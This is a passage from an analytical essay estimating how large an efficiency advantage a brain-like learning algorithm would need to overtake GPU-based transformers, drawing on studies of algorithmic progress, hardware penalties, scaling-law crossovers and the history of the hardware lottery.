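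They would still have seen that the transformer was ahead. Forward-forward is behind backpropagation at every size and falls further behind as models grow, so the trend would have to reverse before it could win. SOLO's trend is better, since its perplexity was 3.6 percent higher than backpropagation's at 340 million weights and 3.1 percent higher at 2 billion. If that continued, SOLO would eventually match backpropagation, but an algorithm with a 10- to 100-fold hardware penalty would have to do much better than that.

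Cost has limited the tests, although many are cheap by industry standards. The ImageNet run with equilibrium propagation took 432 GPU-hours, and *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) describes training a forward-forward variant on ImageNet with two A100s. Barnett estimates that half of the incumbent's innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which also suggests that good ideas often show promise on a small budget.

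Tuning is a bigger problem, because if each run takes twelve times as long, the same budget allows only a twelfth as many attempts to find good settings. Predictive coding is still improving quickly. Kerjan and colleagues mention a recent reformulation that made simulations of it more than 100 times faster.

How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the tests were to reveal a real advantage. Suppose someone thinks an approach has a 50 percent chance of being far more efficient than the incumbent. If it is, the tests so far would have shown it 60 percent of the time. When they show nothing, the chance falls to

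(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 percent

If tight budgets and unsuitable chips gave the tests only a 10 percent chance of revealing a real advantage, the chance that one exists falls only to 47 percent.

For forward-forward, the first case seems closer to the truth, because separate teams have compared it with well-matched baselines and found a gap that widens. The failures are much weaker evidence about whatever algorithm the brain uses. Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and forward-forward are particular guesses about how a network might learn from local information, and Byrnes could accept that none of the three will work and still expect someone to find the right algorithm. Kerjan, Wu and their colleagues also tested only whether each learning rule could match backpropagation when given the same amount of data. That would not reveal whether a different algorithm could learn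 from a thousandth as much, which is the ability that makes the brain so interesting.

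## How fast the incumbent improves

A new learning algorithm that needs another five years of work will have to compete with the transformers of 2031, which will probably need much less computation than today's to do the same things. Estimates of how fast the required computation falls range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that takes 900 FLOP this year will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Despite the name, algorithmic progress includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

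Researchers rarely measure the gains from better methods directly, because retraining old models with new methods is expensive. Instead they collect models whose compute and performance they know, estimate how much performance usually rises with compute, and credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (95 percent interval 1.8 to 6.3). The 2.8 estimate may be too high, because developers with better methods also tended to have bigger budgets, which makes the two effects hard to separate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Parker Whitfill argued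 in a 2025 analysis that correcting for this could cut the total gain by a factor of about ten.

Predicting text is only part of what models do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 each year, with a wide margin of error. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that better methods added 0.30 units a year on this scale and extra compute added 0.27. If compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, the methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 4.5^(0.30/0.27), or about 5.3, each year.

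The figure is higher partly because these tests also reflect training done after a model has learned to predict text. For example, developers now teach models to reason at length before answering, and by one estimate that change alone is equivalent to ten times more pre-training compute. The models then use more computation on every question, which measures of training compute don't count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the true rate is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

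*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates that agree closely, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on the price of running models rather than the cost of training them.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the progress that all developers shared from each company's private advantages. Between periods about 20 months apart, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Among the best models, however, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounts for 80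 to 90 percent of performance.

The savings were much larger for modest abilities. Among major developers' models, the smallest one that could score 15 percent, after a correction for guessing, needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. With smaller developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. That figure depends on a single model, the one that used the least compute, which may be unusually good at this test. Mertens and colleagues found that even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

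This kind of saving, on something a more expensive model can already do, is called catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated it separately at several levels of ability. The estimates had a weighted average of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. The post's author expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

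A commenter thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests or to have seen the questions in training. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

A challenger's expected lead depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the challenger needs 100 times less compute than today's incumbent but never improves, the incumbent would catch up after ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, where the yearly factor is the factor by which the incumbent's compute needs fall each year.

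| Source | What it measures | Factor per year | Years to erase a 100-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gains from known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many tests combined | 6 | 2.6 |
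| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 60 | 1.1 |

The catch-up rates apply only to abilities that AI already has. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, but that doesn't help if no existing model can do what the challenger does. In that case the slower rates are a better guide.

A challenger could also benefit from some of the incumbent's progress. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. If the challenger also learns from text, its developers could use the same data, so those gains wouldn't erode the challenger's advantage.

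### Most of the measured gains depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led study, trained its own models instead of comparing published ones. It started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting weights or the method for tracking word order, with an older version. These experiments, called ablations, measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss after each change.

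Most of the components made less than a twofold difference, and some made almost none. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with a transformer, predicts a total of 21.7. The measured total was 7.9. The team then multiplied this by published estimates for three things it hadn't tested:

- a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few blocks of the network
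- a factor of 3 for better data
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

That brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study led by Ho estimated for 2012 to 2023.

To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million. In these runs, the transformer had the 7.9-fold advantage mentioned earlier at a loss of 5.3 and the 29-fold advantage at a loss of 4.4. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, a transformer without the newer components stayed about the same distance behind the modern one at every size.

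The gap between LSTMs and transformers widens because their losses fall at different rates as compute C increases:

loss = floor + a ÷ C^b

Each design has its own a and b. Solving for the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C gives

gain = k × C^(b_transformer ÷ b_LSTM − 1)

where k is a constant. If both designs had the same b, the gain would be the same at every scale. The team found that b is larger for transformers. By its estimate, the gain over LSTMs would grow 63 percent a year if compute grew at its historical rate of 4.1-fold. That makes the exponent about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.2.

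Better planning of training runs also helped more at large scale. The Chinchilla paper corrected an influential 2020 recipe that put too much of any extra compute into larger networks and too little into more text. The correction makes little difference for small models, but the team calculates that at 2023 budgets it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had really been following the old recipe.

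The total gain from better algorithms since LSTMs is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance of size and data 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically, so that factors add. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

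These totals are extrapolated a long way from very small models, and a slight change in the exponents alters them a lot. An earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli cites, gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs far less than transformers at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### What this means for a challenger tested small

A single small test can't show whether a challenger's compute-equivalent gain will grow with scale. Suppose the gain is 2 in a test with 10^20 FLOP. If it grows as the transformer's did, it will be about 240 at 10^26 FLOP, enough to outweigh a 100-fold hardware penalty. If it stays at 2, it will fall far short of offsetting that penalty.

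Testing at two sizes would help. At 10^18 FLOP, the challenger with the growing gain would have scored only about 0.4 and looked worse than the incumbent, while the other would already have scored 2. Some real algorithms may be like the first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some innovations whose benefits depend on compute help little, or even do harm, until developers scale them up.

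The hardware penalty makes such tests more expensive. An H100 running at 40 percent of peak performs 10^20 operations in about 70 hours. A penalty of 100 raises that to about 290 days. A well-funded company could use 100 GPUs and finish in three days, but a university group might never run the test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests another reason for this. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Anyone who expects to have several times more compute next year has little reason to look for a method that helps only small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods and find many.

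Evidence from Cunningham and colleagues gives this some support. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress at a fixed, modest level of performance can be fast, at least when people compete to achieve it. If that's right, a brain-like algorithm that works well on a few GPUs could have gone undiscovered simply because the big laboratories weren't looking for one.

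### The incumbent also gains new abilities

Efficiency estimates measure how little compute the incumbent needs to match an earlier result. The incumbent is also getting better at the kind of learning that a brain-like algorithm is supposed to do best. One test of this is ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles on which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 2 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent on it in May 2025. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5 percent.

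ARC Prize had by then released ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out what to do. People can solve all of them. At the release in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

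These results don't show that the incumbent learns as efficiently as a person, because the models had enormous amounts of training before they were given the puzzles, and developers may have trained them on similar ones. But a customer who needs a system that picks up a new task from a few examples doesn't care how much text it was trained on. A challenger would have to offer something more, such as retaining what it learns in one session for use in later ones.

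### The incumbent can copy a challenger's best ideas

Developers can borrow individual ideas from a challenger without abandoning the incumbent. Mixture-of-experts networks, for example, already activate only part of the network at any moment, as the brain does. They switch whole blocks on and off instead of single neurons, so the remaining work is still dense matrix multiplication.

An incumbent can erase much of a challenger's lead by copying parts of its method. For example, a challenger might have a compute-equivalent gain of 3,000, the product of a factor of 3 from its training schedule, 10 from replaying old experiences and 100 from a learning rule that gives every connection its own history. With a hardware penalty of 100, it would be 30 times better overall. If the incumbent copies the schedule and the replay and gets the full benefit of both, the challenger's gain falls to 100, which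 only offsets its hardware penalty.

The incumbent might not get the full value of the two borrowed ideas, though. In the ablation experiments, improvements were worth less together than separately, and a transformer may already do some of what replay does. If the ideas made the incumbent 10 times more efficient instead of 30, the challenger would still have a gain of 300 and a threefold lead overall.

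Ideas that run well on GPUs will be the easiest to add to the incumbent. Adding the learning rule that keeps a separate history for every connection would also bring much of the hardware penalty. A challenger is therefore safest from copying if most of its advantage comes from the features that make it slow on GPUs, or if its parts work only together.

### Can AI speed up the incumbent's progress?

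AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, but it found no sustained twofold speed-up. This isn't surprising, because even if that 26 percent took no time, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up the rest.

If the incumbent's pace of improvement truly doubled, threefold progress a year would become ninefold, and a challenger's 100-fold advantage would last about two years instead of four.

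Cunningham and colleagues modeled when AI research would accelerate without any additional people or computing power. For that to happen in their model, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale based on the Rosetta Stone paper, would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. The team thinks this estimate is probably too high, but even if it is right, it comes to only 9 percent a point. They expect that percentage to rise as models improve.

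METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured this more directly by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Human experts need about $2,500 worth of work for every 1 percent improvement on this task. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped by the time each run had cost a few thousand dollars.

AI assistance will probably favour the incumbent at first, because agents do best when they can check their results quickly. An agent can test whether it has sped up an existing program within minutes, whereas finding out whether a new theory of learning works could take months. But AI might also discover the challenger. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built for narrow optimization could come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use.

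### The incumbent's improvements may run out

The incumbent may not keep up this pace. Tadepalli points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Progress so far has also taken rapidly growing effort, with staff numbers at leading AI companies more than doubling each year. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If that relationship holds and the companies stop growing so fast, efficiency will improve more slowly.

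*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that future gains may again depend on finding a fundamentally new architecture, since the transformer brought most past gains and later refinements added little. That would help a challenger, although the new architecture could just as well be another that suits GPUs.

There's no clear sign of a slowdown yet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* split its data at each year from 2016 to 2020 and found faster progress after every split. The difference was very large for 2017 but usually marginal for the other years, so this isn't strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The ARC-AGI scores don't suggest that the incumbent has stopped improving. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible for the years to 2030.

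A shortage of electricity, chips or money could also slow the growth of compute, and with it the gains that depend on scale. The incumbent would then be easier to overtake, but researchers would have fewer chances to demonstrate a challenger whose advantage appears only at large scale.

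## How large an advantage is needed to win

Someone first has to notice that a new algorithm is worth developing. It could then win by doing what the incumbent does for less money, or by doing something the incumbent can't do at any price. The size of the advantage it needs differs enormously between getting noticed, winning on cost, and winning on capability.

### Doing the same work for less

Suppose the incumbent needs C operations today to reach a given level of ability. If its efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C ÷ g^T operations after T years. A challenger that takes those T years to mature will need C ÷ E operations, where E is its compute-equivalent gain over today's incumbent. Each of its operations takes P times as much chip time, where P is the hardware penalty. The two methods use the same amount of chip time when E = P × g^T.

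That assumes equal budgets. If the challenger's developers have only a share s of the incumbent's budget and still want to match its best system, the algorithm has to make up for the missing money too:

break-even advantage = P × g^T ÷ s

With a penalty of 30, threefold progress a year, three years to mature and equal budgets, the challenger needs an advantage of 30 × 3³ = 810. With a thousandth of the budget, it needs 810,000. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then several together.

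| Case | P | g | T (years) | s | Break-even advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 810 |
| Better fit to GPUs | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 270 |
| Worse fit to GPUs | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2,700 |
| Slower incumbent | 30 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 | 280 |
| Faster incumbent | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6,500 |
| Ready in one year | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Ready in five years | 30 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7,300 |
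| A tenth of the budget | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1/10 | 8,100 |
| A thousandth of the budget | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1/1,000 | 810,000 |
| Everything favourable | 10 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Everything unfavourable | 100 | 6 | 5 | 1/1,000 | 780 million |

The budget share s has the largest effect, but it doesn't apply to every contest. A company that sells a cheaper version of an existing product can set s to 1, because its customers compare prices for the same ability. The share matters to a small team that wants to match the best system. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a team with a tenth of the incumbent's budget today and no new money would have 1/1,250 of it in three years, and its break-even advantage would be about a million.

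A good early result would presumably attract investors and raise s, but it might not. Byrnes suggests in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a start-up or university group that finds an algorithm with a much better scaling law might first try to reach human level on the machines it already has, rather than make the algorithm easy to run on a giant cluster and easy for outsiders to understand.

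The right value of g depends on the size of the models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the MIT-led ablation study that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, counting the gains that came only with larger training runs. With training compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the doubling time was about 13 months. Those rates are factors of 3.3 and 1.9 a year. Over three years, with a penalty of 30, a challenger at the frontier would need an advantage of about 1,100, while one competing with small models would need about 200.

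The algorithm could easily take more than three years to mature. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 but didn't publish the Chinchilla recipe for balancing its size and training data until 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that another architecture might need a similar effort.

But the challenger improves during those years as well. If a prototype becomes m times more efficient each year, the advantage it needs at the start is

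prototype's break-even advantage = P × (g ÷ m)^T ÷ s

When m equals g, the delay doesn't raise the required advantage, so a prototype with a penalty of 30 and an equal budget needs an advantage of 30. A new algorithm might even improve faster than the incumbent, since nobody has yet made the easy improvements to it. If half of the incumbent's progress, measured logarithmically, carries over to the challenger, the incumbent's 27-fold improvement over three years puts the challenger only 5.2-fold further behind, and the required advantage in the table's starting case falls from 810 to about 160.

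All of this concerns training, but developers also pay to run the finished system. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple rule for two systems of equal quality:

break-even output = extra training cost ÷ saving per token

If a challenger costs $100 million more to train but saves $1 on every million tokens it produces, it recovers the extra cost after 100 trillion tokens. A challenger that runs badly on GPUs may instead be cheap to train but expensive to use, in which case it wins only on jobs that need little output.

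### Doing something the incumbent can't

Cost parity is irrelevant if the incumbent can't do the job at all. The developers only need to be able to afford the training.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI running a restaurant. He expects people who think in terms of language models to propose collecting emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. Human owners learn on the job without either. Byrnes adds that such a project is often slow or expensive, and may be impossible if the right data doesn't exist. A system that could learn on the job would have buyers even if its training cost far more per operation than a language model's.

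The chip time such a system needs, expressed as the size of an incumbent run that would keep the same chips busy, is

chip time = P × operations in one training run × number of runs

By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute, a twenty-year upbringing takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the new algorithm runs 100 times less efficiently on GPUs, one such run takes as much chip time as a conventional run of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute.

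A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $200,000, and expects the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The estimate doesn't include a hardware penalty. The table uses the $200,000 price and a hardware penalty of 100.

| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOP in 20 years | Cost of one run | Runs possible with Grok 4's chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
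| Byrnes, with his extra factor of 100 | 6.3 × 10^20 | $42,000 | 8,000 |
| Carlsmith's low figure | 6.3 × 10^21 | $420,000 | 800 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 6.3 × 10^23 | $42 million | 8 |
| Carlsmith's high figure | 6.3 × 10^25 | $4.2 billion | 0.08 |
| Level he thinks unlikely to be necessary | 6.3 × 10^29 | $42 trillion | 0.000008 |

The central figure is comparable to what Anthropic spent on training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a hobbyist could afford the amount in the top row. *Foom & Doom 1* describes this kind of scenario, in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

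These prices cover a single successful run. Most research runs fail, and nobody knows how many failures would come first. If each full-size attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, the developers would need ten attempts on average, which would cost $420 million at the central estimate. There would still be a 35 percent chance that the first ten all failed. To be 95 percent sure of success, the developers would have to budget for 29 attempts, or $1.2 billion. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would pay for four attempts, with little left for salaries.

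Developers normally save money by testing ideas on a small scale, but that may be harder with a brain-like algorithm. One percent of a twenty-year upbringing is about ten weeks, and a ten-week-old baby shows few signs of its adult abilities. Researchers could instead train a smaller network for longer and compare it with a small animal such as a mouse, if success at that size is enough to predict that a human-sized version will work. Two thousand experiments at 1 percent of full size would cost as much as 20 full runs, or $840 million at the central estimate.

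Time can also be a limit. If the algorithm has to learn from one experience after another, extra chips may not shorten the run enough to make repeated attempts practical. The commenter who supplied the price thinks affordable compute and heavy investment in AI research don't, on their own, justify putting the chance of a new paradigm within ten years above about 25 percent.

The finished system also has to be worth running. Since the incumbent can't do the work, the system's running cost should be compared with the cost of hiring a person. Even a machine using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need about $20 of electricity an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That's more than many minimum wages, but much less than an engineer costs.

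### Getting noticed

Long before anyone pays for a full-size run, the algorithm has to look good in a small experiment. Its opponent there is a transformer whose settings thousands of people have spent years improving. If that tuning saves the transformer a factor of h in compute, the new method has to beat

- h, if the researchers compare the number of operations
- P × h, if they compare results after the same time on the same chips

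*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example of how large h can be. The team first trained a small LSTM, the older kind of text network, with the dropout settings recommended in the literature. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent memorization. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the study's scaling curve for LSTMs, that difference is worth about eight times the compute, a gain that would have been hidden by one setting inherited from when researchers trained on small collections of text and dropout made sense. With an h of 8 and a penalty of 30, a challenger would need a true advantage of 240 to match the incumbent in equal chip time.

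An improvement to the incumbent can win with a much smaller advantage. Muon, a newer rule for adjusting weights, makes training about 40 percent more compute-efficient. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) calls it a promising candidate to replace the standard rule after nearly a decade. A gain of that size is enough because developers can keep everything else.

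Researchers have more often designed brain-inspired learning rules to match backpropagation than to beat it. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, product feedback alignment classified 69.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with an 18-layer network, compared with 69.7 percent for backpropagation. A version of predictive coding designed to reproduce backpropagation's results matched it on small image collections but used about 100 times the compute. These results interest neuroscientists but give companies no reason to switch from backpropagation.

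*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) reports a more demanding test of direct feedback alignment. This method sends the output error straight to every part of the network through a fixed table of random numbers, so the parts don't have to wait for one another. The paper compared it with backpropagation on language models of 57 million to 509 million weights, tuning each method separately. Direct feedback alignment never beat backpropagation, even under generous counts of its computation. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the paper counted 6ND operations for backpropagation but only 4ND for direct feedback alignment, and then only 2ND, which covers just the forward pass, as if special hardware handled the rest.

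The gap also widened with size. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.040 with direct feedback alignment and −0.071 with backpropagation. A reduction in loss that takes 10 times as much compute with direct feedback alignment takes only 3.7 times as much with backpropagation. Work on direct feedback alignment continues, for example in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026).

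### When the advantage grows with scale

A challenger whose loss falls faster than the incumbent's as training runs grow will eventually overcome any fixed penalty, but whether this matters in practice depends on how large the runs have to be.

Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−α for the incumbent and C^−β for the challenger, with β larger than α. Suppose also that the two methods are equally good, operation for operation, at a compute of C0. In the chip time that lets the incumbent do C operations, the challenger does only C ÷ P. It is ahead when

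(C ÷ (P × C0))^−β < (C ÷ C0)^−α

Solving for C gives the crossover:

C > C0 × P^(β ÷ (β − α))

The exponent is always greater than 1, so the crossover moves by more than the penalty, and by far more when the slopes are similar. The table shows the required size of the incumbent's run as a multiple of C0.

| Penalty P | Slopes 0.05 and 0.07 | Slopes 0.05 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 100 |
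| 30 | 150,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 10 million | 10,000 |

With a penalty of 30 and the closer pair of slopes, if the methods tie at 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 performs in under an hour, the crossover is at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A hundred H100s could perform that many in about six weeks. If the methods tie at 10^22 FLOP, the crossover is at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured slopes of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which transformers replaced. Extended backwards, the two fitted curves meet at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, far below any run in the study. If transformers had suffered a 30-fold hardware penalty, they would have overtaken LSTMs at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. With a 100-fold penalty, the crossover would have been at about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in less than four days.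 A steeper slope can therefore outweigh a poor hardware fit if the curves would otherwise meet at low enough compute.

Such calculations are very sensitive to the slopes. With the incumbent's slope at 0.05 and a penalty of 30, raising the challenger's slope from 0.065 to 0.075 lowers the crossover from 2.5 million times C0 to 27,000 times C0. The MIT-led study's estimate of 3,360-fold total progress is similarly sensitive. It ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the difference between the two slopes was varied by 25 percent and the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP was held fixed.

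Researchers disagree about whether a new design can change the slope. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that today's language models all share the same slope. They attribute this largely to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions sharpen, the softmax makes the corrections to the network shrink in a way that hardly depends on the data. After including the effects of width and depth, they conclude that loss falls in inverse proportion to the one-sixth power of compute. Changing the architecture or the data would then multiply the loss by a constant without changing the slope. If they're right, a challenger with the same slope must have an efficiency gain larger than its GPU penalty from the start, because scaling up won't improve its relative position.

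In experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the saving grew with compute. They start training networks with fewer layers, then copy the middle layers partway through and continue training the deeper networks. Compared with a well-tuned standard transformer, this reduced compute by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. A run with eight times more compute than any used to fit the trend did slightly better than predicted, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. This is good evidence that slopes can change, though two orders of magnitude is a short range for fitting them.

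Liu and Gore project that the gain also grows slowly, by about 11 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 2.7 to 30 would take another 23 tenfold increases, which isn't feasible. Their method runs well on GPUs and doesn't need a gain of 30, but an algorithm that runs much worse on them would need its gain to grow much faster. Liu and Gore accept that a different kind of system could follow different scaling laws. A brain-like algorithm might be one, but there is no evidence yet on whether its gain would grow faster or slower.

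### Why a steeper slope can stay hidden

Between the tie at C0 and the crossover, the challenger reaches a lower loss than the incumbent with the same number of operations, but a higher loss with the same chip time. For example, the slopes might be 0.05 for the incumbent and 0.10 for the challenger, with a penalty of 30. In the chip time the incumbent needs to perform 100 × C0 operations, its removable loss falls 21 percent below the level at C0, while the challenger's falls only 11 percent. A researcher with a fixed number of GPU-hours would reasonably choose the incumbent, although the challenger would overtake it in a run more than nine times longer.

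Researchers would find the slope much earlier if they counted operations and tested at several sizes. With a penalty of 30, a run as large as the largest in Chen and colleagues' fit would take about 11 days on eight H100s.

Each design also needs its own tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their designs with the settings that suited the standard transformer, its improvement in slope disappeared. A team that reuses the transformer's settings to save money could therefore miss such an improvement.

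The choice of test can also hide progress, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. On such a test, a challenger could improve steadily for years and still score close to zero. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes a task with r steps, each of which succeeds with probability q if the earlier ones did, so the chance of completing the task is q^r. With ten steps, a method that gets each step right half the time completes 0.1 percent of tasks. At 90 percent per step it completes 35 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent.

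As compute budgets grow, it takes less skill to recognize an algorithm whose advantage increases with scale. Forethought points out that even a badly written transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might still be 100 times better, instead of 1,000 times. An algorithm that needs a 10^22 FLOP run to show its advantage had little chance of being discovered when only a few laboratories could afford one, and it has a better chance now.

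### Which inputs decide the result

The ratio of Grok 4's training compute to the compute a brain uses during an upbringing is a crude substitute for the challenger's true advantage in the break-even formula. With a penalty of 30 and three years in which the incumbent improves threefold annually, the challenger needs an 810-fold advantage. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute gives a ratio of 800, almost exactly break-even. His low estimate gives 80,000, enough for the challenger to match the incumbent with 1 percent of its budget. His high estimate gives 8, so the challenger would need about 100 times the incumbent's budget.

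Uncertainty about the brain changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, while the usual range for the hardware penalty, 10 to 100, changes it by a factor of 10. Two more years of delay matter almost as much as the hardware penalty's range, because the incumbent improves ninefold in that time. Knowing how many operations the brain's learning method needs would therefore help more than knowing better how GPUs handle sparse operations.

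A team with a thousandth of the incumbent's budget would need an 810,000-fold advantage, which is more than any of Carlsmith's figures allow. Byrnes adds a further factor of 100, without support, which brings the advantage to about 800,000. If he is right about that factor, a small team could roughly match the incumbent's best system. Otherwise the team would need a rich backer or an ability that the incumbent can't offer at any price. Carlsmith's central figure is enough to develop such an ability if the team can raise hundreds of millions of dollars and doesn't fail too often.

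## When hardware fit decided which method won, and when it did not

In the history of computing, some methods won despite fitting the chips poorly, and other good methods lost because they ran badly. The size of the gain each method offered explains much of the difference.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea needs many things to go right at once, so one bad fit can make it fail. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered his ideas about a century later, when they had electronics.

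Software can favour one idea over another in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers worked mostly in LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

She warns that specialized chips now make unusual ideas harder to pursue. Chips built around matrix multiplication speed up mainstream research but do little for other research. Chip designers also tend to optimize for models that already have paying users, and by then those models are an older generation.

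*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, points out that algorithms also influence hardware. It advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, because doing so creates a market for those chips. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg consider that deep learning may have won on merit, because it kept improving as people gave it more computation. But they worry that researchers who all use one kind of chip wouldn't notice what they were missing.

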